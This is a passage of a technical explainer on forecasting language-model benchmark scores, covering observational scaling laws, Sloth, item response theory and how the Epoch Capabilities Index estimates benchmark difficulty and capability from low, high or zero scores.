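| Phi-2 | 2.3 × 10²² | 69% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

By this measure, BLOOM used its compute about a tenth as efficiently as Llama 2, and Phi-2 more than 50 times as efficiently. This comparison overstates Phi-2's advantage because, as Ruan and colleagues point out, its compute figure omits the compute used to generate the synthetic text.

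The equivalent compute also depends on the task. On two-digit multiplication, the published weights put Phi-2 level with a Llama 2 model trained with 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth of Phi-2's equivalent compute on GSM8K. Each task therefore has its own scale of equivalent compute, whereas Epoch's index has one scale for all its benchmarks.

### "Emergent" tasks

Earlier researchers called some abilities emergent because small language models seemed to lack them entirely and larger ones suddenly had them. If the jumps were real, the scores of small language models would not help predict them. Ruan and colleagues argue that the underlying curves are smooth but steep, and that earlier studies included too few language models to trace them.

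Three-digit subtraction shows how this can happen. On the fitted curve, the expected score is 16% for a Llama 2 model with 2.1 × 10²² FLOP and 84% for one with four times as much. A study of five language models spread over several orders of magnitude might include none in that interval, so scores would appear to jump.

At the usual cutoff, many of the weaker models could do arithmetic almost perfectly, which made the prediction trivial. Ruan and colleagues therefore lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its usual value for the arithmetic tasks and left GSM8K out of the score table. The non-arithmetic tasks were harder to predict. On word unscrambling, the fitted curve gives a score of 9% for a Llama 2 model at the cutoff and reaches 50% only at about 14 times that compute.

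On all four main tasks, the predictions for stronger language models followed the actual scores closely. Predictions from compute or parameter count had much larger squared errors. When Ruan and colleagues varied the share of language models they held out from 60% down to 5%, predictions from three abilities had a much lower overall error than those from compute or size in seven of eight set-ups. The predictions missed the exact trend, however, on a task of transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, possibly because none of the benchmarks covers that skill. For questions in Persian, few of the weaker language models scored above chance, and the uncertainty intervals were wider.

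### Agents and prompting methods

AgentBench and AgentBoard test language models as agents, which take many actions in a row to complete a task. Ruan and colleagues used language models further trained to follow instructions, including commercial ones. For each benchmark, they left the top-scoring 10% of models out of the fit (GPT-4 and Claude 2 for AgentBench, GPT-4 for AgentBoard). The fits predicted the scores of these models accurately, although every model used for fitting scored well below them.

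That is a very small test set. In a harder version, which held out the top 20% of models on AgentBench, the predictions followed the general trend but were somewhat too low. A comparison with compute was impossible because the developers of the commercial models had not published their compute figures. Ruan and colleagues also conclude from the large weights on HumanEval that programming ability drives performance as an agent, but the odd weights for subtraction are a reason to treat this as a hypothesis.

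The prompting tests address a practical question. A researcher who finds that a new technique helps small language models wants to know whether it will help large ones. Ruan and colleagues fitted GSM8K scores separately for plain prompting, for chain-of-thought prompting, and for chain-of-thought prompting with self-consistency, where the language model answers five times and the most common answer counts. Their published equations imply these scores:

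| Prompting method | At the compute of Llama-2-7B | At the compute of Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6% | 17% |
| Chain of thought | 17% | 61% |
| Chain of thought with self-consistency | 18% | 66% |

Chain-of-thought prompting adds about 10 percentage points for the smaller language model and 44 for the larger one. Self-consistency adds about one point for the smaller model and five for the larger. The fits again predicted the stronger models' scores better than compute did. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, compute also gave reasonable predictions. Ruan and colleagues suggest that averaging over many tasks removed much of the noise.

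These results depend on which language models are used in the fit. A fit to 12 of the 47 models, chosen by a statistical rule to cover the range of abilities well, predicted GSM8K scores about as accurately as a fit to all 47. Fits to randomly chosen models were much less accurate, even with 16 models.

### Language models released later

Ruan and colleagues published their fitted equations in May 2024 and promised to check them against later releases. By September they had 20 new language models to check, from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, then the most capable open model. Scores from these models are stronger evidence than the original holdouts because nobody could have adjusted the method to fit scores that did not exist yet.

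The equations for the emergent tasks extrapolated accurately to the new language models. On GSM8K, the predictions for plain prompting were somewhat off, though they followed the general trend and were more accurate than predictions from compute. But four months is a short time, and the new models were trained in much the same way as the old ones.

The same update added three harder benchmarks, GPQA (science questions), MATH (competition problems) and BIG-Bench Hard. The fits for these benchmarks were new, so they were not part of the advance predictions. Ruan and colleagues had to include stronger language models in the fitting set because too few weak ones scored above chance. They left out IFEval and MuSR because existing open language models did too poorly on them to support a fit.

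### No common difficulty, and no prediction without scores

The fit doesn't give the task a single difficulty, because many combinations of the three abilities make x zero. With only one ability, x would be zero at exactly one value of that ability, which would be the task's difficulty.

A compute equivalent can only be calculated for one model family at a time. A Llama 2 model would need about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach 50% on word unscrambling and 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach 50% on the Persian questions, so the Persian questions are harder for Llama 2 by this measure. The order could be reversed for a family trained on more Persian text.

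The method also needs some scores above chance on the task itself. The good results on emergent tasks are therefore evidence only about tasks on which a few weak language models have begun to succeed.

### Predicting a language model before it exists

A developer deciding whether to train a larger language model has no benchmark scores for it. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, adapted the approach to this case. They replace the first equation with one that estimates each ability, which they call a skill, from the number of parameters s and the number of training tokens t (a token is a word or part of a word):

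skill = α + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ (log s × log t)

Only the starting level, α, differs between families. All families share the same three slopes, so testing one small language model from a new family is enough to estimate α and predict the skills of the family's larger models. Ruan and colleagues let each family have its own slope, which takes models of several sizes to estimate. Separating parameters from tokens also allows two language models with equal compute to have different skills. In the fitted equations, reasoning depended mainly on size, while knowledge depended on both size and training data.

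Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on 12 benchmarks. For each family in turn, they used only its smallest language model and predicted the scores of the larger ones. Sloth often had lower errors than the alternatives, including an adaptation of Ruan and colleagues' method that predicted the principal components from compute. Sloth's errors were also similar to or lower than those of a version that used size and tokens but fitted every benchmark separately. Sharing a few skills across benchmarks therefore reduced the number of quantities to estimate without making the predictions less accurate.

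In another test, they removed both 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 from the data, predicted the two models' skills, and used those to predict the models' HumanEval scores with fair accuracy. AgentBench had fewer scores, so they had to give all model families the same α to avoid overfitting.

Maia Polo and colleagues also predicted the benefit of repeated attempts. If a language model solves a question with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose p is 50% on one question and 1% on another. The model solves 25.5% of the questions on average with one attempt at each and about 55% with ten, and most of the gain comes from the first question. An average score alone is not enough for this calculation, so they estimated p for each question in the MATH benchmark. They fitted their method to results from seven language models and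 accurately predicted the results of three larger ones.

Sloth still usually needs at least one language model from the family. Its most accurate version learns the shape of the curve from the data with a small neural network, instead of assuming a logistic curve. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that this flexible curve may fail for language models very different from those in the data.

### Forecasts and reasoning models

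Since late 2024, developers have trained many language models to reason at length before they answer. These models' performance depends partly on how much compute they use while answering, which neither training compute nor Sloth's inputs include. Abilities extracted from benchmark scores should reflect some of the benefit of this compute, if the model reasons for about as long on the new task as on the benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues left studying heavier use of compute during answering to future work.

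Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested how well different measures predict later language models. They sorted 38 language models by release date, fitted the earlier ones, predicted the next group, and repeated this as the fitting set grew. To avoid circularity, they left the target benchmark out when they computed the principal component. They used only the first component, with these results over six benchmarks:

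| Predictor | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| First principal component | 6.8 |
| Elo rating from users' votes between pairs of answers | 8.0 |
| Training compute | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

Future language models have no benchmark scores yet, so Pimpale and colleagues also predicted the component from the release date. For frontier language models, this two-step method had a typical error of 8.2 points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from the date. These errors are less certain because there were few frontier language models. For their actual forecasts of agents, they switched to Elo ratings because many frontier language models lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate the component. They also warned that the forecasts might be too low because they did not account for the growing use of compute at answering time.

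Zeng and Papailiopoulos provide a closer test on reasoning models, which make up 51 of the 84 language models in their sparse table. They hid some scores and predicted them with both Ruan and colleagues' method and their own, which fills in the whole table at once. Ruan and colleagues' method had a median error of 5.9 points when the abilities came from the eight best-covered benchmarks, and 12.2 points when they came from the whole table with its gaps filled in. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method had a median error of 4.6 points.

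Much of the difference probably comes from the missing data. Some benchmarks had scores for as few as two language models, while a fit with three abilities has to estimate at least four numbers. Most of the hidden scores also belonged to language models comparable to others in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept that Ruan and colleagues' method is better suited to predicting the scores of a language model stronger than all the others.

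They also tested their own method on 27 language models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, predicting each model's scores from a few of its known scores and data from older models only. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last figure understates the error on unknown scores, because known scores are counted as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores, so with ten known, nearly half of its errors were zero, and its median error of 0.5 was close to the smallest error among the scores that were actually predicted. GPT-5 had 67 scores, and its median error with ten known was 4.2.

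*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) applies observational scaling laws to tasks in which language models simulate human behaviour. Its long-range projections assume that ability keeps rising linearly with log compute, and that the curve from ability to score still holds, at compute levels orders of magnitude beyond those of existing language models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) returns to compute as the predictor but estimates a high percentile of the scores at each level of compute instead of the average. This estimate shows what good further training can achieve from a given starting point, although a better training recipe that is rare in the data could exceed it.

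Zeng and Papailiopoulos split their language models into thirds by release date and used three known scores from each model in the newest third to predict its other scores. Predictions based on the middle third were more accurate than those based on the oldest.

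## What very low and very high scores reveal about difficulty

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives every benchmark a difficulty, including benchmarks on which no language model has scored near 50%. For those, the fit extends a curve from scores near zero to the unobserved 50% point. The logistic equation shows how uncertain the difficulty estimate must be.

### How precisely one score locates difficulty

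Suppose that we know a language model's capability and a benchmark's slope, and want to find the benchmark's difficulty from the model's score. If the difficulty rises by one point, the expected score s falls by about

α × s × (1 − s)

The steepness of the logistic curve at a score s is the slope parameter times s(1 − s). The product s(1 − s) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0196 at 2%. With a slope of 0.1 per point, one extra point of difficulty therefore lowers a score of 50% by about 2.5 percentage points and a score of 2% by about 0.2.

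We divide an error in the score by the same quantity to get the resulting error in the difficulty. With the same slope, an error of one percentage point moves the estimated difficulty by 0.4 points if the score is 50%, and by about 5 if it is 2%. If scores are equally noisy at every level, a difficulty estimate based on a score of 2% is about 13 times less precise than one based on a score of 50%.

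However, scores near zero usually scatter less than scores in the middle. In Epoch AI's noise formula, the typical scatter for a score s is proportional to √(s(1 − s)), so the scatter at 2% is 28% of the scatter at 50%. This reduces the loss of precision from a factor of 13 to about 3.6.

| Score | Error in difficulty relative to a score of 50%, constant noise | The same, Epoch's noise formula |
|---|---|---|
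| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% or 80% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10% or 90% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 5% or 95% | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 2% or 98% | 12.8 | 3.6 |
| 1% or 99% | 25.3 | 5.0 |

The second noise assumption is more realistic, because chance alone produces scatter of that form. If a language model has the same probability s of solving each of n questions, its score typically differs from s by about √(s(1 − s)/n). Epoch's formula gives the same scatter when σ = 1/(2√n), so σ = 0.1 corresponds to 25 such questions.

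Item response theory expresses the same idea as information, a measure of how much an answer narrows down an estimate. For the two-parameter equation, the information from one question is α²P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that information is low when failure or success is nearly certain and highest when the two are about equally likely. The information from several questions adds up, and the error of the estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the total. A question with a 2% chance of a correct answer carries about a thirteenth of the information it would carry at 50%.

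Many real questions are close to this state. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) calculated how much information each question provides about a language model of median capability. On three of its benchmarks (AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio), the vast majority of questions provided little information, and a small number with steep slopes provided most of it.

The formula treats the difficulty as known, which is a weakness when we are trying to estimate it. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) compared the usual calculation, based on the best estimate of each question's parameters, with an average over many plausible values. With the best estimates, a large share of questions appeared to carry almost no information, especially for the weakest and strongest language models. Averaging largely removed this effect, since some of the plausible difficulties were closer to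 the language model's ability. The two methods also ranked the questions differently by usefulness, with a correlation between rankings of +0.28 at the 25th percentile of ability and −0.40 at the 75th.

Epoch AI's entry rule excludes language models with few informative scores. For scores between the rule's limits of 10% and 90%, the error is at most 1.7 times its minimum under Epoch's noise formula. For its separate mathematics and software engineering indices, Epoch requires two scores between 5% and 95%. The published method has no similar rule for benchmarks, even though most of the scores on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, were clustered at the low end in Ho and colleagues' original score table.

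### Why slope and difficulty trade off

So far the slope was known. In practice the fit has to estimate it from the same scores. Solving the logistic equation for difficulty shows why that matters:

D = C + (1/α) × log((1 − s)/s)

At a score of 50% the logarithm is zero, so the difficulty equals the language model's capability whatever the slope. At 2% the logarithm is 3.89, which puts the difficulty 49 points above the language model's capability with WeirdML's slope of 0.08, and 19 points above it with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21. The further the score falls below 50%, the more an error in the slope changes the estimated difficulty.

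Scores from language models of different capability help estimate a benchmark's difficulty because they show how fast the score rises with capability. But far below the halfway point, the logistic curve is almost exponential, so each extra point of capability multiplies the score by a roughly fixed factor. The estimated slope therefore depends on the ratios between scores, and small errors change these ratios a lot when the scores are low.

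In an invented example, three language models with capabilities of 140, 145 and 150 score 2%, 4% and 8% on a new benchmark. A logistic curve fitted to the log odds of these scores has a slope of 0.145 and gives a difficulty of 167. If the weakest model had scored 1%, the slope would be 0.215 and the difficulty 161. At 3%, they would be 0.103 and 174. On a 100-question test, those two scores differ by two correct answers.

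When the scores leave the slope this uncertain, the fit relies on its prior for slopes. If the typical slope is 0.1 per point, Epoch's starting range of 0.6 to 1.65 times that value means the difficulty could be anywhere from 24 to 65 points above the capability of a model that scores 2%.

### Three curves through the same scores

All of these calculations assume that the curve is logistic. The next table instead fits a straight line and a logistic curve with a floor of 1% to the same three invented scores. With that floor, a language model with no relevant ability would still get one question in a hundred right.

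| | 140 | 145 | 150 | 155 | 160 | Capability at which the score reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scores | 2% | 4% | 8% | | | |
| Logistic curve | 2.0% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 15% | 27% | 167 |
| Straight line | 1.7% | 4.7% | 7.7% | 11% | 14% | 221 |
| Logistic curve with 1% floor | 2.0% | 3.8% | 8.3% | 19% | 38% | 163 |

All three curves fit the three scores to within 0.7 percentage points, which is less than the noise on most benchmarks. But their estimates of the halfway point differ by up to 58 points, more than the gap on Epoch's index between the original GPT-4 (about 125) and Claude Fable 5.2 (174). Testing a language model with a capability of 160 would show which curve was closest, because the curves predict scores of 14%, 27% and 38% for it.

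A clipped straight line is a serious alternative to the logistic curve. Ho and colleagues chose the logistic curve as a smooth version of the idea that a benchmark score rises roughly in a straight line with capability between 0% and 100%. They also tested the clipped line, which is flat at 0%, rises at a constant rate and is flat again at 100%. The two performed about equally well in ten-fold cross-validation, which predicts each tenth of the scores from a fit to the other nine. R-squared (the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for) was 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the clipped line. Two standard criteria for comparing fits slightly favoured the logistic curve.

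This result means either curve is adequate for filling gaps in the table, but it doesn't help much in choosing between them for a benchmark with only low scores. Both curves had a typical prediction error of almost 10 percentage points, whereas in the invented example they differ by less than one point wherever there are scores. The hidden scores also come from the same range as the visible ones, so the test doesn't check either curve's estimate of how far away an unobserved halfway point is.

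The shape of the curve of score against capability depends on questions that no language model has solved yet. If question difficulty is spread evenly from easy to hard, the curve is nearly straight over most of its range. If many questions are equally hard, the score stays low for a long stretch and then climbs quickly. The first 8% of questions that models answer correctly are mainly the easiest ones, so they give little information about how difficulty is spread across the other 92%.

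With enough data, results at the extremes can show which curve is right. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives the example of chess ratings, which originally assumed that players' performances followed a normal distribution. Much weaker players won more often than that assumption predicted, and a logistic curve fit the results better. Lewis considers the extreme scores on AI benchmarks too noisy for such a test, and expects the choice of curve to make little difference to the broad trend in capability. That is plausible for language models with many scores in the middle range, where the curves nearly coincide, but the choice could matter more for the estimated difficulty of a benchmark with no scores in that range.

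The gap between the curves shrinks quickly once scores rise. On the original version of FrontierMath, Epoch AI lists GPT-5 nano with a score of 8% and a capability of 138.8, and GPT-5 mini with 19% and 142.0. A logistic curve through these two points reaches 50% at a capability of 147, and a straight line reaches it at 151. That gap is only 4 points, compared with 54 in the invented example. This is not an independent estimate of FrontierMath's difficulty, because the two capabilities come from a fit that already included these scores.

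### Guessing and faulty questions

When a benchmark has a floor above 0% or a ceiling below 100%, Ho and colleagues note, its difficulty corresponds to the midpoint between the two instead of a score of 50%. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the public index now corrects for both limits before fitting. It rescales scores so that random guessing counts as 0% and the highest attainable score, where Epoch knows the error rate, counts as 100%:

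adjusted score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

On a four-option test without faulty questions, a score of 40% becomes 20%.

Rescaling scores so that chance performance counts as zero removes the floor but not the luck in guessing. On 100 four-option questions, a language model that guesses every answer typically scores 4.3 percentage points above or below 25%, which becomes 5.8 points above or below zero after rescaling. Epoch's noise formula, with a σ of 0.1, allows for only 2 points of noise when the expected score is 1%. The fit can therefore give a lucky adjusted score of 5% too much weight. On a test with open answers, a score of 5% would mean that the language model had solved some of the questions.

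A ceiling is harder to correct, because someone has to find the faulty questions first. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* counted known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for 10% to be cautious. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a second version of the benchmark, released in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The index still includes first-version scores for language models not tested on the second version, and Epoch AI now rescales those scores for an error rate of 43% on the three easier tiers and 40% on Tier 4, the hardest.

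Such a revision can change the estimates substantially. If a language model scored 50% on the easier tiers, its adjusted score is 56% with an error rate of 10% and 88% with an error rate of 43%. With a slope of 0.1 per point, the change from 56% to 88% implies a capability 17 points higher for the same benchmark difficulty. If other benchmarks already fix the language model's capability, the benchmark's difficulty must fall by 17 points instead.

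The effect is smaller at low scores. With a ceiling of 60%, a raw score of 2% on Tier 4 becomes 3.3%, which lowers the benchmark's estimated difficulty by about 5 points at the same slope. Undiscovered errors therefore make a hard benchmark look harder than its valid questions are.

### Near-perfect scores

For the same mathematical reason, scores close to 100% give less precise estimates of capability. Suppose that FrontierMath Tier 4 has a difficulty of 162 and a slope of 0.2, and that scores scatter by 4 percentage points at every level. A score of 50% then implies a capability of 162, give or take 0.8, while a score of 95% implies about 177, give or take 4.2. If the scatter were still 4 percentage points at 50% but followed Epoch's noise formula, the capability margin at 95% would be 1.8, because scores near the top vary less under that formula.

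Neither margin includes the risk of faulty questions. The second version of Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, and Epoch AI normally reports scores on the other 41. A language model that solves 39 of these has a capability of about 177 on the assumed curve. If one of the two problems it missed is faulty, its score becomes 39 out of 40, and the implied capability rises to 180. If both are faulty, the score is perfect and the benchmark sets no upper limit on the model's capability.

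If nobody knows that some questions are faulty, capability estimates can instead be too low. The fit may also flatten the benchmark's slope, which changes the capabilities inferred from low scores on the same benchmark. A few faulty questions at the top of the score range can therefore affect estimates for much weaker language models.

### What a benchmark with only zeros can establish

If a language model solves none of the 41 private Tier 4 problems, we can be fairly confident that its expected score on them is below 7%. A model with an expected score of 7% would fail all 41 only about one time in twenty, assuming it had the same chance on every problem. If its chances varied around the same average, it would be even less likely to fail them all.

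Turning this into a difficulty requires a slope. For a language model with a capability of 150, a slope of 0.08 gives a difficulty of at least 182, and a slope of 0.21 gives at least 162. If the slope could be arbitrarily steep, we could safely conclude only that the difficulty is above 150. None of these cases sets an upper limit on the difficulty.

Further scores of zero add little information about difficulty. If a language model with a capability of 130 also scores zero, the limits it implies are 20 points lower than those from the model at 150, so they add nothing new. A zero from another model at 150 would add some evidence, but both models would have failed the same 41 problems, and their failures are unlikely to be independent. One correct answer from a stronger model would be much more informative, because it would begin to set an upper limit.

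The same problem arises in software for human exams when nobody answers a question correctly. Winsteps is a program for the version of item response theory in which all questions share one slope. Its manual page *Extreme scores* explains that zero and perfect scores correspond to infinite values, so the program leaves them out while it estimates everything else. Removing them can leave other test-takers or questions with only zeros or only perfect scores, and the program then removes those too. If every test-taker solves all the questions up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it, this continues until nothing remains. As Lewis points out, such data can put language models and questions in order but cannot show how far apart they are. Information about distances comes from the range in which a language model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others.

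Analysts who want a finite difficulty from a score of zero have to pick a convention. *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* suggests treating a zero as half a correct answer, and mentions a third and a quarter as other common choices. On 41 problems with a slope of 0.1, using half an answer puts the difficulty 44 points above the language model's capability, and using a quarter puts it 51 points above.

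Epoch's replacement of 0% with 0.1% is also a convention, and it treats a score that only sets a lower limit on difficulty as a measurement. With a σ of 0.1, the beta distribution makes a recorded score of 0.1% most likely when the expected score is about 1.2%. That recorded score is about five times less likely when the expected score is 0.1%, because nearly all scores should then be even closer to zero. The replacement therefore counts as evidence against very high difficulties that a true zero would not rule out.

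### Are the hardest benchmarks overestimated?

Ho and colleagues suspected that their difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks were somewhat too high because the newest benchmarks had few good scores, so most of the data lay on the flat part of the curve. They also reported much larger error bars for these benchmarks, which follow mathematically from flat data. Flat data alone doesn't imply an upward bias, although there are several other reasons to expect some bias.

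Equal errors in a low score have unequal effects on the estimated difficulty. With a known slope of 0.1, a score that should be 2% raises the estimate by 7 points if it comes out as 1%, but lowers it by only 4 if it comes out as 3%. If both errors are equally common, the estimate is about 1.4 points too high on average.

The penalty in the original least-squares fit could make a difficulty estimate too high or too low. It favours small difficulties, which lowers the estimate, but it also favours flat slopes. When the score is very low, a flatter slope raises the estimate, because the curve then reaches 50% at a higher capability. Suppose a benchmark's only score is 2%, from a language model whose capability is fixed at 1 on the raw scale. With the penalty that Ho and colleagues used, the fit gives a difficulty of about 2.6 and a slope of about 2.1. That difficulty is too high if the benchmark's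 real slope is 4, which puts its real difficulty at 2.0, and too low if the real slope is 1.5, which puts it at 3.6.

Lewis's results make the first case somewhat more likely. He reran Epoch's code from before the November method change and found that benchmarks released since 2024 had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. Without the penalty, the ratio rose to about 2. The penalty seems to reduce the slopes of newer benchmarks most, which would raise the estimated difficulty of those with only low scores. But Lewis calls this analysis ad hoc, and slopes estimated from low scores are unreliable with or without a penalty. The Bayesian version, which pulls uncertain slopes towards the typical one, should overestimate the difficulty of an unusually steep benchmark and underestimate that of an unusually flat one.

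The shape of the real curve matters more than any of this. In the invented example, a logistic fit would overestimate difficulty by 4 points if the benchmark had a 1% floor, and underestimate it by 54 points if scores rose in a straight line. Undiscovered faulty questions would also make the estimate too high. Keeping only the highest of several scores, as Ho and colleagues did, would make it too low. At a slope of 0.1, a lucky 2% from a language model that usually scores 1% lowers the estimate by 7 points.

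Their suspicion is therefore reasonable for a steep benchmark with undiscovered errors, but probably wrong for one whose questions range widely in difficulty. Low scores alone are not enough to tell which kind a new benchmark is, so researchers have to wait until stronger language models score in the middle of the range.

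## How much the estimates move when the fit is changed

Anyone with a score table can redo the fit with another anchor, another set of benchmarks or another scoring rule. If an estimate changes a lot under an equally reasonable choice, it can't support strong conclusions. Most published checks of this kind concern the capability estimates. They provide much less information about the difficulty estimates, which can change a lot without affecting any capability estimate.

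### The refits by Ho and colleagues

Ho and colleagues used WinoGrande to set the zero and the unit of the scale in their main fit. When they used other benchmarks as the anchor, the capabilities and difficulties changed very little after conversion to the same scale. This was mostly to be expected, because a new anchor can affect the converted results only through the small penalty on extreme values. The check therefore shows that the penalty has little influence. It could not have revealed whether the scores leave a benchmark's difficulty uncertain, because every version of the fit used the same scores.

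When the minimum of four benchmark scores per language model was loosened, the estimated capabilities looked much the same, but more language models had implausibly high or low values. If a language model has only one score, the fit can choose a capability that matches it, however lucky or unlucky the score was. That score therefore gives no information about the benchmark's difficulty. A language model with two scores gives a little, because the same capability has to fit both.

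In the most informative check, Ho and colleagues dropped a random selection of benchmarks, refitted the index to the rest and measured how fast the frontier was rising, repeating this 100 times. The median was 0.54 units a year, close to the 0.55 in the main fit, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. On Epoch's public scale, this range is roughly 10 to 15 points a year. They don't report what fraction they dropped, which matters because fits that share 90% of their benchmarks will nearly always agree.

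The range is about as wide as the 95% confidence interval for the main estimate, 0.45 to 0.67. It reflects the choice of benchmarks, whereas the confidence interval reflects how far individual frontier language models lie from a straight line. An interval that allows for both would have to be wider than either.

A stable growth rate is weak evidence that the difficulty estimates are stable. A benchmark on which every language model scores close to zero hardly affects any model's estimated capability, so its estimated difficulty could change by 50 points without changing the growth rate. Checks on capabilities are therefore least able to test the difficulty estimates that are most uncertain.

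Ho and colleagues also repeated their main analysis, which starts in 2023, with about 100 earlier scores added to cover older language models. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, went from 2.65 to 2.61, and the original GPT-4 went from 1.60 to 1.62. These shifts are almost entirely a change in the scale's unit. If all the gaps in the first fit are shrunk by 6%, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 fall at the same positions between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as in the second fit, to two decimal places.

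The growth rate fell further, from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. The change of unit accounts for only about 0.03 of the drop, and the rest comes from averaging over a longer period. So the growth rate can change a lot while the relative positions of language models stay the same, and the reverse is also possible.

### Benchmarks that developers optimise for

Developers may train language models to do well on the benchmarks they advertise. To check for this, Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities separately from two sets of recent benchmarks. The first set, which they called "optimized-for", contained the nine benchmarks released since 2024 on which at least one of eight large developers had published a result. These included SWE-bench Verified, FrontierMath and OSWorld, a test of computer use. The second set contained the ten other recent benchmarks with the most scores.

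To put the two separate fits on the same scale, Ho and colleagues included one benchmark in both sets as an anchor, repeating this with each of the 19 benchmarks. On average, language models' capability estimates were 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks. That is almost 3 points on the public index, or two to three months of progress at 0.55 units a year.

To test whether chance could produce such a gap, they split the benchmarks at random 100 times for each anchor. Depending on the anchor, 10% to 37% of the random splits gave a gap at least as large as the real one, with an average of 22%. These percentages are the p-values, so the gap is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

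There could still be an effect, because random splits of so few benchmarks often produce large gaps. If these gaps follow a normal curve around zero, a p-value of 0.22 implies that their typical size is 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test counted gaps in both directions. A true effect of 0.3 units, more than six months of progress, would then be compatible with the data. The 19 p-values also aren't independent, because they come from the same benchmarks in different arrangements.

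The test also has a blind spot. Suppose training for a benchmark helps every language model as much as δ extra units of capability would. The logistic equation then contains

α((C + δ) − D) = α(C − (D − δ))

and the fit can match the scores just as well by making the benchmark δ easier. Apart from the small penalty, no capability changes. The comparison can detect optimisation that helps some language models more than others, but not optimisation that helps them all equally, which shows up as a lower difficulty.

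A gap could also arise without developers training for the benchmarks. The advertised set consists largely of coding, mathematics and computer use, while the other set includes creative writing and guessing where a photo was taken. Developers may care more about the first group of skills and improve them for all users, regardless of the benchmarks. Publishing a result on a benchmark once is weak evidence that a developer trained for it, so some benchmarks are probably in the wrong set, which would shrink any real gap.

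### How much each benchmark counts

A fit has no list of weights, but some benchmarks still count for more than others. Near its best value, a language model's capability in the least-squares fit is roughly a weighted average of the capabilities that its separate scores imply. The weight of each score s is

(α × s × (1 − s))²

so steep benchmarks dominate when scores are near the middle. With Epoch's published slopes of 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML, a score near 50% on ARC-AGI has about seven times the weight of one on WeirdML. If a language model's ARC-AGI score implies a capability of 140 and its WeirdML score implies 150, the fit will put it at about 141. These weights depend on slopes that come from the same table, so a new batch of scores can change how much a benchmark counts for every language model that took it.

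The estimates also depend on how many entries each benchmark has, because a benchmark split into two halves adds its error to the total twice. Suppose two benchmarks have equal slopes, and one implies a capability of 140 and the other 150. The estimate is 145. If someone enters the second benchmark as two halves, the estimate rises to (140 + 150 + 150)/3, or 146.7. The new capabilities then change the estimated difficulties of all the other benchmarks.

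The Bayesian version estimates the noise of each benchmark, which corrects for this only in part. If the noise comes only from the limited number of questions, each half is noisier than the whole and gets half its weight, so the total weight stays the same. But a language model can also score above or below what the fit predicts because it is unusually good or bad at the subject. The difference will then be about the same on both halves, and the second half will wrongly count as independent evidence. For large benchmarks, most of the difference between actual and predicted scores is of this kind. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, so chance alone would move a score near 50% by only 0.4 percentage points.

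Benchmark creators determine much of this weighting when they decide what to publish as one benchmark. MMLU and FrontierMath Tier 4, which has 43 problems, each count as one entry in Epoch's table. Epoch AI also lists FrontierMath's easier tiers as a separate entry, and includes both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and both OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. The newer versions are harder or contain different tasks, but a language model that is good at visual puzzles still benefits twice, once from each ARC-AGI entry.

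Ho and colleagues suggest that users could give more weight to the benchmarks they trust or care about. Epoch's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering are an extreme case, since they give all other benchmarks a weight of zero. Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry*, a staff page that summarizes recent reports, lists their values from September 2026. GPT-6 Astra had 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering. It led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on the general index but trailed it by three in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167.

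### The same language models in three fits

Epoch AI's revisions to its index also test how much the estimates move. An early version, from autumn 2025, used 1,123 scores, and Epoch AI lists its values for many language models. Ho and colleagues' table had 1,324 scores and used the same least-squares method. The table below puts both sets of values on one scale, converted so that they agree on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on GPT-5 at its high setting. The first two columns show OpenAI's reasoning models at their high setting. The last column gives the values and 90% intervals that Epoch AI published in September 2026.

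| Language model | Early index | Ho and colleagues | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 144.3 | 146.4 | 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5) |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 146.4 | |
| o4-mini | 143.5 | 145.4 | |
| o1 | 140.7 | 141.0 | 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7) |
| Claude Opus 4 (16K thinking) | 139.9 | 140.5 | |
| o1-mini | 136.8 | 138.2 | 136.6 (133.0 to 138.0) |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.5 | 136.5 | |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 125.1 | |

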